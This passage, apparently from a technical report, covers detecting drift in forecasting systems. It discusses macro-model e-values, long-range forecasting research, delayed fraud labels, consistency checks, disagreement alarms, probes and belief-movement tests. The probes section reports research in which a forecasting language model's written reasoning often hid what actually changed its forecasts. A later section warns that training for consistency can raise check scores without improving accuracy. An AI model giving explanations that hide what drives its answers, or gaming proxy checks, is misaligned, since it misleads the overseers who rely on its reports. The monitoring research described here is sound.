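The euro-area factor model is the clearest case of drift. Its e-value stayed near 1 for most of the record and rose sharply during the inflation surge, when the model's forecasts were too narrow. The percentiles for the whole period still looked fairly even, because the good years outnumbered the bad ones.

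The comparison probably makes the bets look a little better than they should. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is better at detecting forecasts that are consistently too high or too low than forecasts that are too narrow, and the main fault of the vector autoregressions was that their forecasts were too narrow. A full-sample test designed to detect narrow forecasts might also have caught some of these cases, but it could not have dated them.

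At longer horizons the bets lost power. The forecast from the 20-month average shows this best, because the full-sample test rejected it at every horizon in the United States and Switzerland. The table gives the highest value of its average capital in each economy:

| Horizon | Alarm threshold at the 1% level | United States | Switzerland | Euro area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 100 | $2\times10^{34}$ | $3\times10^{9}$ | $3\times10^{7}$ |
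| 3 months | 299 | $3.5\times10^{13}$ | 12,000 | 2,000 |
| 6 months | 487 | 3.2 million | 11 | 96 |
| 12 months | 675 | 3,500 | 9 | 5 |

(The alarm rule averages each stream's own peak, so it can give somewhat higher figures than these.) Some of the decline may be real, since a method can be better calibrated at one horizon than another. But the euro area's 12-month forecasts provide fewer than 15 outcomes per stream, which is too few rounds for almost any bet to grow much.

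The full-sample test flagged some long-horizon forecasts that the bets did not. For the 20-month average in the euro area, the test's p-value at 12 months was 0.01, while the e-value from the bets never rose above about 5. This doesn't prove the bets wrong, because the test assumes independent outcomes. Twelve-month forecasts made in successive months share most of their errors, so the test's p-values at long horizons are too small.

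Very large faults still showed up at every horizon. During the inflation surge, the e-values against the euro area's vector autoregressions at 12 months passed $10^{50}$. For one of these models, almost 10% of all outcomes were so far outside the forecast that the PIT was effectively 0 or 1. But an alarm at this horizon is about forecasts made a year earlier, so repairing the model six months before the alarm would not have prevented it.

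The more sophisticated models, the vector autoregressions, were overconfident in most regions and at most horizons, while the simple autoregression and the forecast of no change were often well calibrated. This is a reason to keep a simple forecast running beside a complicated one, particularly when the outcomes that could show the complicated one to be miscalibrated are a year away.

### Forecasts over 25 years

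Even human forecasters have hardly any track record on questions that take more than a few years to resolve. Open Philanthropy found that old long-range forecasts are often too vague to score. A precise forecast may also be impossible to check if the agency that once measured the quantity no longer does so reliably.

The main exception is *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024), which scored 5-, 10- and 25-year forecasts made by 13 people in 1988 and 34 people in 1997. One set of questions asked which countries would test nuclear weapons and declare that they had them. Another set, from 1997 only, asked which countries would break up or see their borders change. The researchers chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a reasonable chance of being accurate. Over 25 years, a change happened in 5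 of 42 nuclear cases and 9 of 40 border cases.

| Average over all three horizons | Nuclear, experts | Nuclear, others | Borders, experts | Borders, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.034 | 0.057 | 0.097 | 0.092 |
| Miscalibration | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Discrimination | 0.046 | 0.023 | 0.033 | 0.038 |

Experts on nuclear proliferation did clearly better than the others, almost entirely because they were better at telling likely cases from unlikely ones. Experts on borders had no advantage. On both subjects, the experts beat a forecast that always gave the true base rate for each period, even though nobody could have known that rate in advance.

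The Brier score worsened by about 0.002 per year of horizon on nuclear questions and 0.005 on border questions. This may be because more changes had time to happen, rather than because the forecasters knew less about the distant future. Only one of the 42 nuclear cases had changed within 5 years, and five had changed within 25. Outcome uncertainty on the nuclear questions therefore rose from 0.023 to 0.105, twice as much as the forecasters' scores worsened over the same 20 years.

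The evidence is thinner than it looks from the number of forecasts. The five nuclear changes involve only India, Pakistan and North Korea, because the 1988 and 1997 questions overlap. Pakistan's tests in 1998 also followed India's. Some of the statistical tests treat a country's 5-, 10- and 25-year forecasts as separate observations, although one event can settle all three. Tetlock and colleagues also fault the design because forecasters had little time and could answer only in steps of 10 percentage points, so 65% of answers were zero.

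The researchers checked how much the results depended on which events happened. The experts' lead would have been larger if Iran had acquired a nuclear weapon before 2022. It would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war, so a single event in 25 years could have changed the conclusion about who forecasts better.

The study covers only human forecasters, as Astral Codex Ten points out, so for AI it shows at most that some questions can be forecast better than the base rate 25 years ahead. No language model has a record of that length, and a present-day model can't simply be tested on the 1997 questions, because its training data contain the answers. ForecastBench will have its first ten-year outcomes in 2034, for forecasts made by models that were already obsolete in 2026.

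The border forecasts worsened two and a half times as fast as the nuclear ones, so a developer can't measure how much accuracy a system loses between one month and one year across all topics, then extrapolate to ten years for a single topic. Tetlock and colleagues also found that accuracy fell more slowly on the subject where expertise had already helped at short range. If that holds for machines, a system that clearly beats the base rate on a topic over one year would deserve more trust on the same topic over ten. This is a guess based on two topics and 47 people, but a developer can begin to test it in July 2027, when ForecastBench's first three-year outcomes arrive.

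## Signals available before outcomes arrive

A developer who can't wait for long-range outcomes has to rely on proxy signals, which are earlier measurements that may indicate later accuracy. Examples include unusually jumpy revisions and contradictions between a system's forecasts. All proxy signals share a limit that follows from the definition of drift.

Suppose a system gives 0.8 to every candidate with a five-point polling lead, and 80% of such candidates used to win. Polls then begin to miss many of the opponents' voters, and only 60% of these candidates win. The system's expected Brier score worsens from 0.16 to 0.28. Until the results come in, however, the questions, news, polls and forecasts look exactly as they would if nothing had changed, so any alarm calculated from them is equally likely to go off in either case. In the earlier notation, $P(x)$ and $P(p\mid x)$ are the same and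 only $P(o\mid x)$ differs. More data of the same kind can't help the developer detect the change, which requires either outcomes or an assumption about how the world changes.

### A fraud study with delayed outcomes

Banks have the same problem because they often don't learn that a payment was fraudulent until weeks later. In *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, Solozobov (2026) tested proxy signals on 590,540 online transactions, 3.5% of them fraudulent. Solozobov trained a simple classifier on the first 30 days and monitored it over the next five 30-day windows. The signals were the classifier's uncertainty, the distribution of its scores and the distribution of 52 input variables.

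| Change made to the data | Windows in which the signals detected it |
|---|---|
| Growing random noise in three inputs | 5 of 5 |
| Noise in the inputs, and 3% to 30% of outcomes flipped | 5 of 5 |
| A growing share of frauds relabelled as legitimate, inputs untouched | 0 of 5 |

By the last window of the relabelling test, the classifier's F1 score, which combines the share of frauds caught with the share of alarms that are right, was 0.008. Without the relabelling it would have been 0.142. The signals were identical in both cases. (This wasn't quite pure concept drift, since relabelling frauds also lowers the base rate.)

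The zero was certain in advance, because the signals depend only on the inputs and the inputs hadn't changed. The perfect detection rates are also less impressive than they look, because Solozobov counted a detection when the combined signal differed from its value for the same window without the added noise, and a real monitor has no noise-free copy to compare against. In the first window with noise alone, the signals detected a harmless change, since the classifier's F1 score was 0.179 with the noise and 0.178 without it.

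Solozobov also simulated periods of 30 to 180 days without outcomes, using a score from 0 to 1 for how well the available evidence supports decisions. Between day 30 and day 180, the score fell from 0.51 to 0.04 without drift and from 0.42 to 0.01 with concept drift. These figures depend heavily on weights and decay rates that Solozobov chose, so they mainly illustrate how the evidence weakens as the wait for outcomes grows.

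Evidence from live systems is scarce. Naveed and colleagues found 78 sources that present a monitoring approach or tool. Only nine included an evaluation in live production, and 45 had no formal evaluation.

### Estimating the score from confidence

If a system is calibrated, a forecast of $p$ has an expected Brier penalty of $p(1-p)$. Averaging this over all new forecasts gives an estimate of the system's score on the day it makes them. The three quarters used earlier to split the Brier score show when this works. The table also includes the population stability index (PSI), which banks use to measure how far a distribution has moved. If $e_k$ is the share of forecasts with value $k$ in Quarter A and $a_k$ the share in a later quarter,

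$$\text{PSI}=\sum_k (a_k-e_k)\ln\frac{a_k}{e_k}.$$

Banks typically treat a PSI above 0.2 as a significant shift.

| | Quarter A | Quarter B | Quarter C |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSI compared with Quarter A | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Brier score estimated from confidence | 0.122 | 0.186 | 0.122 |
| Actual Brier score | 0.122 | 0.186 | 0.206 |

In Quarter B the estimate is exactly right before any outcome has arrived. It is right whether the questions were harder or the search tool had failed, because in both cases the system answered 0.5 when it lacked information. In Quarter C the system's forecasts were no longer calibrated, but it used each probability as often as in Quarter A, and neither signal changed.

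The error in the estimate is the average of $(o-p)(1-2p)$, the quantity used in Spiegelhalter's z-test once outcomes are known. Estimating accuracy from confidence therefore assumes that the system would pass that test.

If the assumption fails, the estimate can move in the opposite direction from the real score. In an earlier example, an unchanged recalibration step turned a correct 0.80 into 0.92. The real score worsened from 0.160 to 0.174, but the estimate would have improved from 0.160 to 0.074. A developer can get a slightly better estimate by replacing each $p$ with the frequency from the latest reliability diagram, but that frequency comes from old outcomes and may no longer hold.

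An agent's confidence while it works on a question is an imperfect guide to its accuracy. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) recorded an agent's probabilities at successive stages of its research. On 229 ForecastBench questions, the agent's average Brier score improved from 0.200 at the first stage to 0.160 at the last, but higher confidence didn't always come with better forecasts.

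### Forecasts that contradict each other

Suppose a system gives the Democrats and the Republicans each a 60% chance of winning the same presidential election. If it bet at those odds, a trader could sell it a bet on each party for 60 cents, with each bet paying $1 if that party won. The trader would collect $1.20 and pay out at most $1.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measure contradictions by the profit that such a trader could guarantee against a standard automated market maker. For a question with forecast $p$ and its negation with forecast $q$, the profit is

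$$V=-2\ln\left(\sqrt{p(1-q)}+\sqrt{(1-p)\,q}\right),$$

which is zero when $p+q=1$. Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 give 0.01, the level at which the researchers count a check as failed. The two 60% forecasts give 0.04. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 also miss a total of 1 by 0.1, but they give 0.06, because the measure is more sensitive near 0% and 100%.

The researchers used ten such checks. One tests whether conditional forecasts are consistent. If a forecaster gives a bill a 50% chance of passing the House and, if it does, a 60% chance of passing the Senate, its forecast for the bill passing both must be 30%. They ran the checks on forecasters built from eight language models, using questions with known answers, and correlated each forecaster's inconsistency with its Brier score. For comparison, they also correlated the Brier score with the forecaster's error rate on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

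| Correlation with the Brier score | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions made from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Question and its negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Conditional forecasts | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Errors on MMLU | 0.55 | 0.38 |

The conditional check did well on both sets of questions. The ten checks combined were only slightly better than the general-knowledge test, which suggests that part of the correlation exists because stronger models do better on most tasks. The experiment also compared different models at one time, so it didn't test whether a single system's consistency falls when its accuracy does, which is necessary for detecting drift.

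A system that answers 50% to everything passes the negation check, since its forecasts for an event and its negation add up to 1. It fails the conditional check, because its forecasts for A and for B given A multiply to 0.25, but its forecast for both A and B is 0.5. This may be one reason conditional forecasts are more revealing. But a system that relies on outdated polls can pass every check, because its forecasts can be consistent with each other and still be wrong.

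Consistency checks are most useful after an update. A developer can keep a fixed set of unresolved questions and run the same checks on the old and new versions, which takes hours rather than months. If half of the checks normally fail, detecting a rise to 60% takes about 390 checks per version, or fewer if the two versions' results are correlated. A failure rate of one half is realistic for older models. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the better reasoning models of 2024, failed the negation check on 58% of the pairs from forecasting sites. Paleka and colleagues have published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by 2028.

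### Disagreement between models and with the market

Models that agree on familiar cases often disagree on unfamiliar ones. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, turn this into an alarm called D3M. It works in three steps:

1. Train a classifier whose last layer represents many plausible variants of the model.
2. On familiar data, draw a set of variants and record the highest rate at which any of them disagrees with the main model. Repeat this on many samples to find the normal range.
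3. Do the same on a batch of new cases, and raise an alarm if the result is above the 90th percentile of the normal range.

D3M detected known drops in a model's accuracy more often with larger batches of new cases. With batches of 10, it raised an alarm 38% of the time for heart-disease patients from other hospitals and 89% of the time for tissue images from other hospitals. With batches of 50, the rates were 69% and 99%. The heart-disease results varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points at the larger batch size. On hospital records from 2018 onwards, where the model's accuracy hardly changed, D3M gave few false alarms, which is an advantage over methods that react to any change in the inputs.

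Nguyen and colleagues prove guarantees for an idealised version, assuming that the correct answer for a given input stays the same. The guarantees therefore don't cover a change in what polls imply about elections.

D3M also needs access to the inside of the model, which a developer who rents one doesn't have. The developer can instead track the spread between the system's agents. If $n$ agents give forecasts $p_i$ with an average of $\bar p$, then

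$$\frac1n\sum_i(p_i-o)^2=(\bar p-o)^2+\frac1n\sum_i(p_i-\bar p)^2.$$

The left side is the agents' average Brier penalty. The last term is their disagreement, which is known as soon as they answer. For the three agents that answered 0.62, 0.70 and 0.75, it is 0.003. The other term, the penalty of the averaged forecast, depends on the outcome, so agents that share a broken search tool may agree perfectly and still all be wrong.

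Distance from a market price is easy to measure too, but hard to interpret. If the system forecasts $p$, the market price is $m$ and the true probability is $q$, the system's expected Brier penalty minus the market's is

$$(p-q)^2-(m-q)^2=(p-m)(p+m-2q).$$

Suppose the system forecasts 0.70 for an event and the market forecasts 0.60. The system's expected Brier score is worse than the market's by 0.01 if the true probability is 0.60, and better by 0.01 if it is 0.70. The gap between the forecasts is the same in both cases, so it can't show which one is right.

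Even when models are given market prices, their forecasts normally differ from those prices. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that the forecasts mostly stayed close to the prices but were usually less extreme. Llama 4 Scout's forecasts were less confident even when the market price was near certainty. However, the comparison covers only outcomes that happened, and on those the better informed of two calibrated forecasters always gives higher probabilities on average. Some of the apparent caution may therefore be a lack of information. A sudden change in the usual distance from the market price after an update is a good reason to read the affected forecasts, but a system that copies the price will show no change.

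### Signals inside the model

A developer with access to a model's weights can also look at its internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers, called probes, to estimate from these activations whether a forecast would be correct. They mainly studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model trained for forecasting by a company where some of them work. The probes' estimates were much better calibrated than the confidence the model stated in words, and the same was true for two models from another developer.

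The researchers then removed news articles from the prompt and compared the forecasts before and after. In 23% of the cases where this had a large effect on the forecast, the model's written reasoning didn't change to match. The size of the effect correlated more strongly with changes in the probes' readings (0.57) than with changes in the written reasoning (0.22), and the probes predicted the direction of the forecast's change 84% of the time. Reading a system's explanations is therefore a weak way to learn what drives its forecasts. The model was more honest about false evidence that the researchers had planted, concealing its influence in only 2.9% of cases.

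Before any outcome arrives, probes could show that a system has stopped using a news source. Using them to estimate accuracy is riskier, because they are trained on resolved questions to recognize internal states that went with correct answers. If the world changes and the model doesn't, the probe gives the same estimate for the same state, even if that state no longer goes with correct answers. If the developer replaces the model, the activations have new meanings and the probe must be retrained, again on resolved questions.

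### The belief-movement test

The way a system revises its forecasts is informative even while the questions are open. A coherent forecaster can't predict the direction of its own next revision. If it expects to say 0.7 tomorrow, it should say 0.7 today. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, build a test on this principle. It compares the squared revision from $p_t$ to $p_{t+1}$ with the fall in uncertainty, measured as $p(1-p)$. Expanding the squares gives

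$$(p_{t+1}-p_t)^2-\big[p_t(1-p_t)-p_{t+1}(1-p_{t+1})\big]=(2p_t-1)(p_t-p_{t+1}).$$

For a coherent forecaster, the expected value of $p_{t+1}$ is $p_t$, so the expected squared revision equals the expected fall in $p(1-p)$.

A forecast that two coin tosses will both land heads provides a simple check. The forecast starts at 0.25, so the initial uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. If the first coin lands tails, the forecast drops to 0 and the squared revision is 0.0625. If it lands heads, the forecast rises to 0.5 and then moves to 0 or 1, so the squared revisions total 0.0625 + 0.25 = 0.3125. The two cases are equally likely, so the average total is 0.1875, which equals the initial uncertainty.

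Suppose a system has 100 questions that are due in several years. It gives 0.30 to each and revises its forecasts every month. After a year, average uncertainty, $p(1-p)$, has fallen from 0.21 to 0.20, so the squared revisions on each question should add up to about 0.01, which corresponds to typical monthly revisions of 3 percentage points. If revisions are typically 5 points instead, their squares add up to $12\times0.05^2=0.03$, three times the expected total.

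To see whether this could be luck, the developer averages the right side of the equation over all $n$ revisions and divides by its standard error. The average excess is 0.02/12 = 0.0017 per revision. With forecasts near 0.30, its standard deviation is about 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02, so

$$z=\frac{0.0017\times\sqrt{1200}}{0.02}\approx 2.9.$$

The system is revising too much. With only 20 questions, $z$ would be 1.3, and the same excess could be due to chance. These figures assume that revisions are independent, so a news event that moves many forecasts at once would weaken the evidence.

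Slow questions pose a further problem, because most of their movement may come from rare jumps. Suppose a coup has a 20% chance of happening within two years and is equally likely at any time in that period. If there is no coup, a coherent forecast falls to zero in tiny steps, and the squares of those steps add up to less than 0.002. If there is a coup, the forecast jumps to 1 and the total is about 0.8. The average, weighted by probability, is 0.16, as it should be, but a handful of questions without a jump would make a perfect forecaster seem to revise far too little.

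Augenblick and Rabin therefore advise using the test only when the squared revisions in the dataset add up to at least 3, a rule of thumb from simulations. A question that starts at 0.30 and is followed to resolution contributes 0.21 on average, so about 15 questions are enough. In the example, a coherent system's questions contribute only 0.01 each in the first year, so the developer would need 300.

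The test detects both overreaction to news and random variation between runs. If each forecast contains independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$, the excess per revision is $2\sigma^2$. Noise with a standard deviation of 2.9 percentage points would explain the whole excess in the example. Too little movement can mean the system underreacts to news.

Several faults don't affect the test's result. At a forecast of 0.5, the factor $2p_t-1$ is zero, so revisions from that forecast don't count. A system that ignores a piece of news also passes, because its forecasts look like those of a coherent forecaster who never saw the news. The test could therefore miss the broken search tool. A developer can check for this fault by giving the system an important news item and seeing whether its forecast changes. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) compared models'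 revisions with those of human forecasters and concluded that models tended not to treat new information as evidence that should change their probabilities.

A ratio of movement to uncertainty reduction above 1 isn't unusual. Augenblick and Rabin found a ratio of 1.2 among more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) cites controlled experiments in which language models' beliefs also failed to satisfy the condition behind the test. It is therefore more useful to compare a system's ratio with its own ratio in earlier periods than with 1. That comparison can still mislead if the strength of the evidence changes between periods. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people and markets overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong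 evidence. If language models do the same, a system's ratio would rise in a quiet year, when most evidence is weak, even if the system hadn't changed.

A simpler, related test fits a straight line to the revisions against the starting forecast. *Martingale Score* (2025) uses the slope of this line, which is zero for a coherent forecaster. If forecasts of 0.8 typically rise to 0.85 and forecasts of 0.2 fall to 0.15, the slope is 0.17, which suggests that the system's revisions reinforce its initial forecasts. Noise lowers the slope, because a forecast that is too high by chance tends to fall next time. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) applies both tests to language-model agents and corrects both for this noise.

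### Short horizons as stand-ins for long ones

Questions that resolve within a month are the most tempting substitute for questions that take years, because they provide real outcomes. They can reveal changes in the world as well as in the system, provided that the developer selects them by due date to avoid the bias from early resolutions. But they can miss faults that appear only at longer horizons.

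FutureSearch found a possible case in its replay tests. It ran Claude Opus 4.8 at maximum effort in two harnesses, its own and the model vendor's. On questions 30 days ahead, the two versions tied (p = 0.95), so a developer who tested only at 30 days would have called them equal. At 60 days, the vendor's harness had a Brier score of 0.154 on yes-or-no questions, while FutureSearch's own stayed nearly flat at 0.143 to 0.145 (p = 0.03).

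This is suggestive but not strong evidence that the horizon caused the gap. FutureSearch compared several models and settings, so one p-value of 0.03 isn't surprising. Testing the horizon's effect also requires comparing the gap at 60 days with the gap at 30. If both have the same margin of error and the questions are independent, the difference between them is only about 1.5 standard errors, which chance could easily produce. FutureSearch does report that GPT-5.5 seemed to have the same weakness in its vendor's harness, and plans to add questions with longer horizons.

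Such differences are likely because accuracy on a question due next week depends mostly on finding the latest news, while accuracy on one due in five years depends more on base rates and on how fast things change. A new search tool could improve the first skill without affecting the second. Tetlock and colleagues' study showed that the relation between short and long horizons also differs by topic.

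A bad short-horizon result is therefore more informative than a good one. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an update has damaged a system's one-year forecasts. The developer runs a test that detects damage to 30-day forecasts 80% of the time and gives a false alarm 5% of the time when there is none. If all damage to one-year forecasts also affects 30-day forecasts, passing the test lowers the chance of damage from 10% to 2%. If only 30% of it does, passing lowers the chance only to 8%.

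Developers can estimate that share only by comparing short- and long-horizon results for many past versions. They can do this for a one-year horizon but not yet for a ten-year one. Asking two versions to forecast the same subject 7, 30, 90 and 180 days ahead at least shows whether the gap between them grows with the horizon.

### Milestones that become targets

Another way to get early outcomes is to ask about steps on the way to a distant event. Suppose a system gives a 30% chance that a country will test a nuclear weapon by 2036. A useful milestone is whether the country expels international inspectors by the end of 2027. The system gives this a 40% chance, and it puts the chance of a test at 60% if the inspectors leave and 10% if they stay. These forecasts are consistent:

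$$0.4\times0.6+0.6\times0.1=0.30$$

By 2028, a set of such milestones would show whether events given a 40% chance happen about 40% of the time, but it wouldn't test the 60% chance assigned to a weapons test after an expulsion. If the true chance is only 30%, the forecast for 2036 should have been 18%, and the system could still have a perfect record on milestones. The same limit applies here, because the link between the early evidence and the final outcome can be wrong, or can change, without affecting the early evidence.

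Milestones are most useful when the developer sets them for several different paths to the event and records the conditional forecasts in advance. If the inspectors do leave, the forecast should move from 30% to about 60%, unless other news has arrived in the meantime. If it stays at 30% without such news, the system's forecasts are inconsistent, and the developer can see this nine years before the final outcome.

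Any proxy becomes less reliable once people optimize for it (Goodhart's law). Suppose a proxy has a correlation of 0.6 with accuracy across possible versions of a system, and a developer picks the version that scores highest on the proxy out of 20. If both are normally distributed, the chosen version will on average be 1.9 standard deviations above the mean on the proxy but only 1.1 on accuracy. The gain in accuracy will be even smaller if optimizing for the proxy weakens the correlation.

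Optimising forecasts for consistency can break its correlation with accuracy. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that asks GPT-4o mini related questions and adjusts its answers to remove contradictions. The adjusted forecasts became more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but they didn't reliably improve on other checks or become more accurate. The researchers warn that a model trained for consistency could likewise score better on the checks without forecasting more accurately.

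The people whose actions the system forecasts can also manipulate a milestone. A government that knows analysts are watching for the expulsion of inspectors can let the inspectors stay and continue its programme elsewhere. The expulsion question would then resolve as No, and the system would lower its forecast even though the risk had not fallen.

Developers can protect a proxy by using it only for monitoring, never to choose or train a version. They should also log its value with every forecast. When the outcomes arrive, they can check whether the proxy moved before accuracy fell, and how often it moved without a later fall in accuracy.
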